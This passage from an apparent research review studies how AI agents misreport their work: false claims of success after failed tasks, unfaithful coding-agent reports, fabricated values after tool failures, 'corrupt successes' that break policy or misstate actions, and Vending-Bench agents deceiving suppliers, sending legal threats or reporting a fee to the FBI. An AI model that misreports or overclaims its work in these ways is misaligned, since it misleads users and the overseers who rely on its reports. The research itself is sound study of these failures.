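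Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 (36%) ended with a false claim of success. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but only 3% for telecom. Across models, the share ranged from 13% to 79%. It was highest for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model whose written reasoning tended to justify the claim without checking it.

A program assigned these labels by searching the closing messages of failed runs for phrases such as "successfully" or "all set". The search could also flag an agent that truthfully reported a refund but failed another part of the task. People who checked 100 of the labels agreed with 92% of them.

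In the telecom tasks, unlike the airline and retail tasks, the simulated customer can also act on the system and check its state. If an agent wrongly says a phone now works, the customer may correct it immediately. This could explain the 3%, but the telecom tasks differ in other ways too, and Advani notes that establishing the cause would require more settings of this kind.

Coding agents make similar claims in real work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 agent reports with the logs of the work. The reports came from randomly chosen sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between software developers and their agents. In 162 of the reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the log supported, and 57 had three or more such claims.

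The researchers examined cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent then admitted the error. They sorted 339 claims from these cases into four kinds, and some claims fell under more than one.

| Kind of claim | Share | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | Calling incomplete work complete (110 claims); promising behaviour in a situation the code doesn't handle (71); treating an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing works (56) |
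| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Wrong account of a check's outcome (21), of an action (13) or of a quantity (11) |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | A cause the evidence doesn't establish (25); an incorrect rule about how software behaves (17) |
| Evidence attached to the wrong thing | 8.3% | Wrong object (13), wrong version (12) or wrong source (3) |

One agent created four to-do files and reported that the number of pending to-dos had gone from 6 to 14, but the directory contained 10. Another agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had passed on the old version, and the new one hadn't started.

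Not all of these claims are groundedness failures under the three-step test. An agent that edits some code and wrongly predicts that the edit will solve the problem has made a reasoning error. If it reports that the problem is solved, it also asserts a result it never observed. The 37.24% therefore covers more than agents misreading their records. The breakdown by kind is also biased, because it covers only claims that a user noticed and an agent admitted, and a wrong count is easier to notice than a wrong explanation of how a library works.

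The researchers also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in a report, compare each with the log and give evidence for its judgment. The kinds in the table guide what it looks for. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

They tested both on 2,356 claims. Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are right, recall is the share of unfaithful claims it finds, and the F1 score combines them:

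*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 90.93% | 86.98% | 88.91% |
| Baseline | 78.75% | 59.71% | 67.92% |

Most of the gain came from finding unfaithful claims that the baseline missed. In one report, FaithDetector caught an agent describing a list as having "infinite scroll" although the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. The baseline missed this. The two methods differ in several respects, so the comparison doesn't show how much the list of kinds contributed. FaithDetector still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, and it sometimes required too much evidence. For example, it flagged a claim that an installation had created a certain file, although that installation normally creates it.

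### After a tool has failed

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests how models report failed tool calls. Each of its 100 tasks gives the model a user's request and the record of a tool call that has already failed, for example because an attachment was missing or a test runner crashed. The model only has to write the reply, so a false claim can't result from choosing the wrong tool or giving up too early.

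Six models answered each task twice under three sets of instructions, which gave 3,600 replies. The baseline set asked for an accurate and helpful reply. The second told the model not to claim anything it hadn't observed and to disclose the problem. The third required separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action. Human annotators marked false claims of success, details the model couldn't have known, and whether the reply was useful.

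| Instructions | False success | Fabricated detail | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Told to be transparent | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Four required fields | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

Under the baseline instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 falsely claimed success in 34.0% of replies, GPT-5.6 Terra in 25.0% and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in 6.0%. With the four fields, no model exceeded 2%. The benchmark contains no tasks in which the tool worked, so it can't show whether the fields would also make agents less likely to report real successes.

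The 22.8% baseline average combines requests with very different rates. Among the first three models tested, the rate reached 85.0% when the user demanded a choice between fixed options, and it was also high when the user asked the agent to hide the failure. It was close to zero when the request was neutral or urgent, or suggested an expected answer. The average therefore depends heavily on the benchmark's mix of requests and shouldn't be read as the rate in ordinary use.

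In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) varied how clearly a tool showed that it had failed. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts, such as a bank balance, from fictional company systems, and the tool never returned a usable value. Two kinds of failure were marked as errors, while six others were marked "ok" but had a value that was missing, out of date, garbled or blacked out.

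The researchers counted a reply as dishonest if it presented a value without warning or blamed an invented rule for withholding one. Under a typical set of instructions, 14.10% of replies were dishonest, and none of these came after a result marked as an error. When the tool returned "[REDACTED]" with the status "ok", the rate was 45.3%. That rate includes replies that repeated "[REDACTED]" as if it were the value, though a customer is much less likely to be misled by a balance of "[REDACTED]" than by an invented sum.

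Zhu and colleagues found many false claims after visible failures, while Sethi and colleagues found none. Differences in the requests probably explain much of this. Sethi and colleagues plainly asked for a value, and Zhu and colleagues' models also did well when nobody pushed them to choose an option or hide the problem.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran longer tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. They introduced nine types of fault into 30 tasks and collected 2,100 runs from four agents. Claude Opus 5.5, which was not one of the four, graded the answers. In 17.3% of runs, the agent presented a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, and was 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

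When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended this way, compared with 15.3% when the system refused access to a file. In one case, an agent read half of a table and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the true total was $48,750.

The agent correctly added up the rows it received, although Kaynar and colleagues call this a fabrication. The unsupported part of its answer was "across all rows", because nothing in its record showed that the table was complete. Some of the cases they call fabrications are therefore closer to the "Vortex Labs" search, where the answer was false but matched an incomplete record.

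### Correct results with a false account

A test that checks only the final result gives full marks to an agent that reaches it while misinforming the user. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this "corrupt success". They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. For each run they multiplied the ordinary success score *U*, which is 1 or 0, by six further scores of 1 or 0:

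*U′ = U × I(policy followed) × I(policy stated correctly) × I(actions reported correctly) × I(data reported correctly) × I(user's wishes respected) × I(questions answered)*

A single violation reduces the score to 0. GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks fell from 79% to 58%, so about 27% of its successes were corrupt. Mistral's success rate on airline tasks fell from 40% to 9%, so 78% of its successes were corrupt.

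The researchers then read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and counted the kinds of violation.

| Violation | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported retrieved data | 5.4% | 17.4% | 28.4% |
| Misstated the airline's policy | 29.7% | 47.8% | 26.3% |
| Reported actions that didn't match its tool calls | 18.9% | 2.2% | 14.7% |
| Broke the policy | 35.1% | 30.4% | 24.2% |
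| Misread the user's wishes or left a question unanswered | 10.8% | 2.2% | 6.3% |

Cao and colleagues use "faithfulness" for false statements about data and policy, which make up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 65% of Kimi's and 55% of Mistral's. If false reports of actions are included, since they are also ungrounded, the shares rise to 54%, 67% and 69%. For each model, then, more than half of the violations were false statements about something in the agent's record, and the rest were mostly forbidden actions. GPT-5 made the initial judgments, including those about its own runs. Human reviewers confirmed about 94% to 95% of the flagged cases but didn't look for violations that GPT-5 had missed.

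An agent can also overstate the work behind a correct answer. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,790 runs of research agents built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers divided each run into stretches with a single purpose, such as searching or checking a source, and experts marked the stretches that contained a harmful error. Harmful errors occurred in 36.9% of the runs that ended with the right answer.

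In one task, the main agent had to find the title of an essay that a history student had written in 2008. One clue was that the author had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. The main agent passed the search to a second agent, which reported that the historian Alexis Peri fit the clues and had given seven talks. The log contains no searches by the second agent, and several of the talks it listed weren't clearly about the siege. The main agent accepted the report and added that it had confirmed Peri's education and the essay's acknowledgments. In its final answer, it gave the correct title and said it had verified every clue independently.

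This didn't harm users who wanted only the title, but anyone who planned to rely on the evidence, for instance by quoting the number of talks, would have trusted a check that doesn't appear in the log.

### Explanations and how far researchers have tested them

The best-tested explanation is that agents are under pressure to answer and have no accepted way to report a failure. Sethi and colleagues tested this by changing only the instructions. When they required the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer, dishonest replies fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Replies improved on 92 of the 688 questions and got worse on one. An instruction to check the result that gave no explicit alternative to answering reduced the rate only to 6.54%.

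This supports the explanation, but the added text also listed what counts as a failure, including empty results and redacted values. The list may have helped the model recognise failures as well as report them. Testing the status line without the list would separate the two effects.

Evidence about pressure from the user is weaker. Zhu and colleagues' results fit the idea that demanding a definite choice leads to false claims, while the near-zero rate for urgent requests suggests that urgency alone doesn't. But they used different tasks for each type of request, so the tasks might account for the difference.

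Kaynar and colleagues also found no sign that agents make up answers because they have used up their allowed steps retrying a broken tool. Agents that retried a visibly failing call at least three times gave a false answer in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once.

That doesn't mean retrying makes agents more honest, because the runs counted as having no retries include those in which the tool silently returned partial data. Nothing visibly failed in those runs, and they produced the most false answers. When the system refused access outright, the rate of false answers stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

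The same study found that false answers rose by 8.3 percentage points without reasoning before each step. Some of these errors evidently happen because the model doesn't consider whether a result is complete. But reasoning isn't a reliable safeguard, because Qwen3-Max-Thinking often claimed success in its failed runs.

Training may also cause the problem. If graders reward finished tasks and confident reports without checking the claims in them, a model could learn to write such reports whether or not they are true. Yang and colleagues repeat this suggestion from earlier work by Tang and colleagues and describe it as untested. The closest evidence they cite comes from Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model trained to predict what tools would return began adding assurances of success to its predictions. Its scores from an LLM judge rose, but its accuracy didn't. So a flawed grader can teach a model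 to overclaim, at least in that setting. Researchers could test whether this happens with agents' reports by training two copies of a model on the same tasks and rewarding only one for accurate reporting.

An agent may also lose detail when it condenses its results. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran a program that checks code for errors and kept only the lines containing "Checked". This filter removed the output that could have corrected the agent, leaving only "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied.", and the agent reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error and showed that the same line can appear alongside error messages.

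The research agents' runs seem to support the same conclusion. Experts marked errors in 2.9% of the stretches where the agent searched, 60.5% of those where it decided on an answer, and 51.8% of those where it wrote the answer up. But Wang, Feng and colleagues also count a stretch as an error if it repeats an earlier mistake, so after a wrong decision the written answer is usually counted as an error too. The figures therefore don't show how many errors began during the writing.

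None of these studies directly tested whether lost detail causes the errors. An experimenter could give an agent the ten tickets and have it write the report from the search results in some runs and from its own notes in others. If detail lost in the notes causes the errors, the reports written from notes should contain more of them, and the wrong values should already appear in the notes. The confabulations on LongMemEval suggest that this isn't the only cause, since the model sometimes made up an answer even when the correct one was in its context.

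## Do longer runs cause more of these failures?

A longer run gives an agent more chances to fail, so long runs would contain more failures even if every step were equally reliable. In experiments on models from 2025, greater length often also made each step less reliable, though the effect depended on the model and the kind of length.

### Four kinds of length

A run can be long in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), steps, elapsed time or sessions. An agent that opens one huge log file has a long context after a single step. An agent that clicks through 300 short pages takes many more steps but may read less text. When a user comes back after a month, the run is long in elapsed time, though the record may be only a few lines. An assistant that has talked to the same person 50 times has many sessions, but each may be short.

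The number of steps, the amount of text and the running time tend to grow together in practice. *AgencyBench* (Liu, 2026) describes tasks that take on average 90 tool calls, a million tokens and hours of running time, so a failure there could come from any of the three. *Context as an Environment* (2026) gives the two larger sizes of LongMemEval, the test of memory for earlier conversations, as roughly 50 and 500 past conversations per question, or about 115,000 and 1.5 million tokens. Similarly, a system might do worse on the larger version because of the number of conversations or because of the amount of text.

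Run length is hard to interpret because failures also make runs longer. The agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner" spent 81 turns waiting for a reply because of its own mistakes. To avoid this problem, Wang, Bai and colleagues measure a task by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026). By this measure, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 is an eight-action task, even if an agent takes 50 actions because it keeps failing at the checkout.

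### How errors add up

Small error rates add up over many steps, as they do over the values in a long report. If each step is right with independent probability *p*, a run of *t* steps is free of errors with probability *pᵗ*. For 100 steps,

*0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37* and *0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90*.

If each step has an independent 99% chance of being correct, 63% of 100-step runs will contain an error, even though the last step is as reliable as the first. A high failure rate in long runs therefore doesn't show that steps become less reliable as a run gets longer. To show that, researchers have to compare the error rate per step early and late in a run.

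Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the length *H* at which a model's chance of a perfect run drops to *s*:

*H = ln(s) / ln(p)*.

With *s* at one half, a model that gets 99% of steps right lasts about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right lasts about 693. Their scores on a test of single steps would be almost the same.

The formula assumes that agents never correct themselves, but some do. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, recovered from the email address it had invented. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but in real runs one wrong customer ID can make the next five calls wrong. Errors are then concentrated in fewer runs, and more runs have no errors than the formula predicts.

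### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues designed a task to measure the error rate at each step. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, it gets a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. If "river" is 23, "chair" is −41 and "bread" is 8, the correct replies are 23, −18 and −10. The model doesn't need to plan, because each word determines which number to add, and it doesn't need outside knowledge, because the dictionary is in its context.

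The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have had an 86% chance after 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on, so a constant error rate accumulating over more turns doesn't fully explain the decline.

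Accuracy could have fallen because the context was getting longer or because it was filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models still did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, which suggests that length contributed. When more of the earlier answers were wrong, accuracy on turn 100 fell further, even though the context was the same length. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a model learns to continue text in the most likely way, so a long list of wrong answers makes another wrong answer more likely.

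Larger model size helped with long histories but didn't remove the effect of earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect on turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as the share of earlier errors rose.

Reasoning removed the self-conditioning effect. When the Qwen3 models could reason before answering, their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors didn't lower accuracy. Training may also have helped, since reinforcement learning rewards a model for being right rather than for continuing a pattern. For models that didn't reason, removing the earlier history reduced self-conditioning, while asking them to check their own answers only partly worked.

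A wrong total can be either kind of error under the three-step test, because the model may have misread the dictionary or the last total, or read both correctly and added them incorrectly. The models were much more accurate when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them. But the published accuracy figures combine both kinds of error, so they don't show how much of the decline came from a loss of groundedness.

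*Pigeonholing* (2026) tested whether a model's initial confidence protects it from earlier mistakes. The researchers ran each problem 50 times with wrong answers already in the conversation and 50 times without. If confidence protected the model, the problems it solved most reliably without the wrong answers would also be the ones it solved most reliably with them. For the small model Gemma2 9B, the rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.30 after two wrong answers and about zero after ten. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 0.73, so that model's easiest problems mostly stayed its easiest. These correlations don't measure how far accuracy fell.

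In a real run, a mistake can also change the outside world. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) notes that the experiments on self-conditioning used rewritten histories with no environment. If an agent cancels the wrong order and the harness then deletes that step from the record, the agent no longer has a bad example to copy, but it also has no reason to restore the order.

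### Why many updates are hard for a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Within a layer, the model processes in parallel all the tokens it has read. This works well for finding a fact, but less well for following a chain of updates in which each depends on the one before.

Suppose three employees share the on-call shifts, and an agent reads three changes to the schedule.

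| After | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Ana | Ben | Cara |
| Swap Monday and Tuesday | Ben | Ana | Cara |
| Swap Tuesday and Wednesday | Ben | Cara | Ana |
| Swap Monday and Tuesday | Cara | Ben | Ana |

Cara now works on Monday, but no message in the record links Cara with Monday. The agent has to follow every swap in order, because reversing the first two would leave Ana on Monday. With 200 swaps, the agent could need more sequential steps than the model has layers. Some tasks have a shortcut, such as adding a list of numbers in groups, which works because the order doesn't affect the total. Without a shortcut, the model has to write down intermediate results, since each token it writes gets a new pass through the layers and later tokens can build on it.

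Models handled far more words with written reasoning when Sinha and colleagues gave them many words at once and asked only for the final total. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably handle more than six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432 and GPT-5 handled 2,176, each with at least 80% accuracy. These models are from 2025, and the researchers note that training on such tasks could change the results.

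Writing down the state also helps over many turns. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used Qwen3 models from the same range of sizes and had them write a counter at every step, read it back and add one. The counter stayed accurate where the running total had failed, probably because adding one is much easier than looking up a number and adding two digits. But inserting blocks of extra text disrupted the counter far more than the rest of the work at each step. The same paper describes an earlier experiment with 196 dependent tool calls, in which the model lost count of rounds that it had to number without writing the count down.

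### Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents on a task that is more like a job than keeping a running total. Each agent gets $500 and a simulated vending machine to run. It researches products, orders them from suppliers by email, has a second agent stock the machine, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. Each of these tasks is easy. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens, but the agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens and has to use notes for anything older.

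Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of $2,218 over five runs, while one person who tried the task for five hours reached $844. But Claude sold nothing in its worst run, and every model failed in some runs.

The breakdowns often began when the agent assumed an order had arrived because it was the delivery date given in the supplier's email. Deliveries could come later in the day, so the attempt to stock the machine failed. Under the three-step test, this assumption was ungrounded because the record contained only an expected date. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. Instead, in its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the products came, and accused the supplier of keeping its money. It sent legal threats every day, eventually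 giving the supplier one second to respond. In other runs, agents forgot orders they had placed.

Backlund and Petersson checked whether these breakdowns happened when the agent's 30,000-token memory filled up. The table shows the average day of each model's last sale and the average day its memory filled up.

| Model | Sales stopped | Memory full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | day 102 | day 51 |
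| o3-mini | day 86 | day 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | day 71 | day 57 |
| GPT-4o | day 65 | day 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | day 50 | day 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | day 35 | day 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | day 25 | day 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | day 15 | day 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | day 8 | day 32 |

The correlation between the day an agent's memory fills and the day it breaks down is only 0.167, and the researchers conclude that a growing input can't be the whole explanation. But this correlation is weak evidence, because removing a single model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, raises it to 0.81. Even the higher figure wouldn't show that full memory causes breakdowns, since an agent that sends few messages per day will tend to reach both points on a later date.

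The timing of the failures is more informative, and it counts against the idea that agents fail only because their input is growing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its input had stopped growing, and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its memory was full. Lost history could still be a cause. Once the memory is full, the harness drops an old message for every new one, so an agent that fails 51 days later may have lost something it needed. When the researchers gave GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of memory, the agents with more memory did worse, but this is only suggestive because each setting had five runs and the results varied widely between runs.

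Newer models do far better. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version with late deliveries and dishonest suppliers. Each run covers a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The company reports that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and show no signs of decline. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Part of the improvement may come from the better note and reminder tools that Andon Labs added.

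A high balance doesn't prove that an agent kept track of the facts. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived suppliers, and Claude Opus 5.5 misrepresented terms it had agreed with them. Anyone counting false statements in these logs would have to separate tracking errors from bargaining tactics.

### Long records and crowded ones

A model can also have trouble with a long record it did not produce. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with logs of a game in which an agent has to identify a hidden Pokémon. The agent searches for candidates by attribute and makes a guess, and the environment replies with how each attribute of the guess compares with the target. Software plays the game and generates logs of 32,000 to 4 million tokens. The tested model then answers questions about a log, such as how often a certain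 reply occurred.

The logs come in two formats. In the concise format, the search tool returns only the candidates that match every attribute, so a log of a given length contains hundreds of rounds. In the verbose format, the tool returns a full list for each attribute, so a log of the same length contains far fewer. For each question, the researchers calculated how many tokens a model has to cover to collect the evidence. The table shows GPT-4.1's results on logs of 128,000 tokens.

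| Format | Question about | Tokens needed for the evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | Environment's replies | 536 | 68.2% |
| Concise | Environment's replies | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Concise | Tool results | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Verbose | Tool results | 11,440 | 25.3% |

All four rows have the same total length, yet accuracy ranges from 25% to 68%. Questions about the environment's replies were harder when the log had more rounds, and questions about tool results were harder when each result was longer. Accuracy fell as the evidence took up more tokens, and Fang and colleagues consider this the main reason for the differences. Other explanations remain possible because there are only four averages and the questions differ between rows.

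Scores also depended on total length. Those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 fell sharply beyond 256,000 tokens and were below 40% and 30% respectively at a million, while Grok 4.1 stayed above 50% even at two million. When the researchers replaced the Pokémon and their attributes with codes such as "Item_84", nearly every model scored close to zero on working out the hidden target. With the real names, GPT-4.1 had scored roughly 30% to 40% on shorter logs. This suggests that the models had relied partly on what they knew about Pokémon instead of tracking the clues.

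Software wrote the logs, so the models had none of their own mistakes to imitate. The decline must therefore come from reading the logs and not from self-conditioning.

### Where the facts are, and "Don't make it up"

A wrong answer in *AgentLongBench* might be an invention, a misreading or a miscount. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) measured invention separately in *Not All Needles Are Found*. They hid made-up facts about fictional characters in Honoré de Balzac's *La Comédie Humaine*, a series of novels about two million tokens long, and asked 30 questions about each version of the text. The text stated some of the answers, implied others, and gave none for the remaining questions. When the text gives no answer, a faithful model reports that instead of inventing one.

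The researchers tested four models at ten input lengths, up to each model's maximum, and placed the facts at ten depths in the text. The table compares each model's average over all lengths with its result at that maximum.

| Model and full length | Facts found, all lengths | Facts found, full length | Faithful, all lengths | Faithful, full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1,000,000 tokens | 98.4% | 99.0% | 86.5% | 86.0% |
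| GPT-5 mini, 272,000 | 96.4% | 89.0% | 74.1% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 175,000 | 78.7% | 68.0% | 83.2% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 128,000 | 99.4% | 99.0% | 86.7% | 84.0% |

GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 missed more facts at full length, while the other two models missed hardly any. Invented facts increased much less, with Claude Haiku 4.5 losing 5 points on faithfulness and no other model losing more than 3. The averages include the full-length results, so the gap between short and full-length texts is probably somewhat larger than the table shows. The researchers produced the shorter texts by summarising the novels, which changed the writing along with the length.

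The position of the facts mattered for some models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was weakest at drawing inferences from facts in the middle of the text. In one test at full length, GPT-5 mini found all ten facts when most were near the beginning and end, but none when they were clustered around the middle. The test needs repeating because the ten answers came from a single reply, and one bad reply could have produced all ten failures. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili report that chance is a very unlikely explanation (*p* ≈ 0.00001), but their calculation treats the answers as independent.

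Half of the tests included an extra instruction to answer "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the information was missing, ending with "Don't make it up". At full length, this raised GPT-5 mini's faithfulness from 73% to 90%, but it cut the share of facts the model found from 89% to 72% and its correct inferences from 88% to 68%. The model now answered that facts were missing when they were in the text. The instruction made little difference to Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it made DeepSeek-V3.2 slightly more faithful with almost no loss on the other two measures.

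A model that answered "not mentioned" every time would score 100% on faithfulness. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this faithfulness masking. For an agent, a false "not mentioned" is also a groundedness failure. An agent that overlooks a customer's email address and says it doesn't have one contradicts its record, even though it has invented nothing.

### Which failures appear in longer tasks

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* examines which kinds of failure become more common as tasks get longer. Wang, Bai and colleagues built tasks in web browsing, operating systems, databases and robot simulation, and lengthened them by adding subtasks. They collected more than 3,100 runs from versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4. Success rates held fairly steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply at a different point in each kind of task.

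If errors were independent and equally likely throughout, the curve would drop most at the start and less later. The sharp later drop suggests that performance gets worse during the run, though the added subtasks may have been harder than the original ones.

The researchers sorted failures into seven categories. They consider three of them typical of long tasks:

- Forgetting, in which an instruction is still in the context but no longer affects what the agent does. For example, the user says never to touch the payments data, and the agent later proposes deleting an index from the payments tables.
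- Accumulated errors, in which later steps build on an earlier mistake.
- Memory limits, in which the harness has cut or summarised something the agent needs.

The other four also occur in short tasks. One is false assumptions, such as entering a made-up name and email address in a contact form or inventing database columns. By this classification, fabricated parameters are not specific to long runs.

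Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. The breakdown they cite combines tasks of all lengths, so it shows which failures are common but not which increase with length. The result also follows partly from the definitions, because an agent can't exceed its memory in a short task. A stronger test would compare how often each failure occurs per step in short and long versions of the same task.

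### What compaction loses

Compaction usually turns the older part of a run into a summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes what triggers it. If the model can read at most *L* tokens, the harness compacts the history *H* once

*length(H) ≥ αL*,

where *α* is a fraction that the developer chooses. With a limit of 200,000 tokens and *α* at 0.8, compaction starts at 160,000. According to *Slipstream* (2026), it is now a routine part of long runs, and developers often trigger it well before the context is full because models tend to get worse as their input grows.

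A summary is shorter than the original, so different histories can produce the same summary. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that records coin tosses. If it summarizes 100 tosses as "52 heads, 48 tails", about 9 × 10²⁸ different sequences fit that summary, and the agent can no longer recover the result of the 37th toss. *KVMem* (2026) argues more generally that a summary may omit details the agent needs later, unless those needs are known when the summary is written. For example, it might leave out a delivery date that seemed unimportant until the customer asked for a refund.

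Repeated compaction makes this worse, because each new summary includes a summary of the last one. If a detail had a 95% chance of surviving each round, it would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten. In practice, some details are more likely to survive than others, and one that survives the first round is probably more likely to survive later ones.

A summary can also introduce mistakes. In the earlier example of ten support tickets, the agent had looked for replies on only one of the three high-priority tickets. If the summary reads "checked the high-priority tickets, no replies", the agent will carry on as though it had checked all three. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that an agent can't detect such an error from the summary alone, because the text that would reveal it is gone. Under the three-step test, the agent's next statement agrees with its record, and the groundedness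 failure happened earlier, when the model wrote the summary.

The model that writes the summary also has to read the long history, so long inputs cause problems for it too. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that a model asked to compress 96,000 tokens tends to write short and inconsistent summaries.

These arguments show that compaction can lose or distort details, but not how often it does. *AgentLongBench* provides some indirect evidence. It tested Qwen3-30B with four external memory systems that store or condense the history and retrieve parts of it. The model did better at most lengths when it read the full log instead. The guessing game is an unusually severe test because every clue matters, so performance might suffer less on a job where most of the history is irrelevant. The memory systems also differ from the summaries that coding agents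 use.

It may help if the agent knows that it is reading a summary, because it then has a reason to look up missing details again. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) found that harnesses differ in how much information they give the agent about this. The coding agent Pi, for example, begins every compacted context with a one-sentence notice that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation.

### Evidence for each type of failure

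The evidence that longer runs cause more failures is strongest for answers that contradict retrieved data. With more tokens in their context, several models from 2025 missed or misreported facts in it, and with more rounds, GPT-4.1 had more trouble keeping track of the environment's replies. Models also kept a running total less reliably over more turns, at least for models that didn't reason first. None of these experiments tested whether longer runs make an answer contradict itself, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's report on ticket priorities did.

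For temporal confusion, the length that matters is elapsed time, and the results are mixed. A longer break between sessions led to more errors when the harness inserted the date but made little difference when the agent had to look it up. Vending-Bench shows agents misjudging delivery times during long runs, but one of the clearest cases came in a run of only about 18 simulated days, and nobody compared the error rate early in a run with the rate later on.

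Fabricated parameters have the weakest link to length. In the Balzac experiment, fabrication rose only slightly with the number of tokens, though the experiment tested answers and not tool calls. Wang, Bai and colleagues found made-up values in short tasks too. Compaction could plausibly increase fabrication by removing an identifier the agent still needs. A direct test would give an agent the same order search after 10, 100 and 1,000 unrelated steps, with and without compaction, and count wrong years and invented addresses separately.

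## How can these failures be detected?

Detecting a groundedness failure requires comparing what the agent did or said with a reference. The reference can be the agent's record, the system it worked on, another model's reading of the run, or signals inside the agent's own model. Each comparison catches only some failures. For example, a check on tool calls can catch an invented email address but not a mislabelled ticket in the final answer.

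### Errors and evidence in 95 failed runs

A detector needs some sign of the error. Wang and colleagues looked for such signs in their 95 failed runs, all from systems of cooperating agents. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at research questions. Magentic-One, in which one agent directs four specialists, produced 29 of the 88, and CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a new team for each task, produced 59. The other seven runs came from MAD, a mixed collection of multi-agent logs.

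A separate instance of Claude read each run in full and filled in a form with 38 fields. The fields included the earliest error that contributed to the final failure, whether anything in the run contradicted that error before the failure, and how the agents responded. Claude had to cite the place in the log where each event occurred so that a reader could check it.

| What started the failure | Runs | Share |
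|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 | 42% |
| Fabrication | 25 | 26% |
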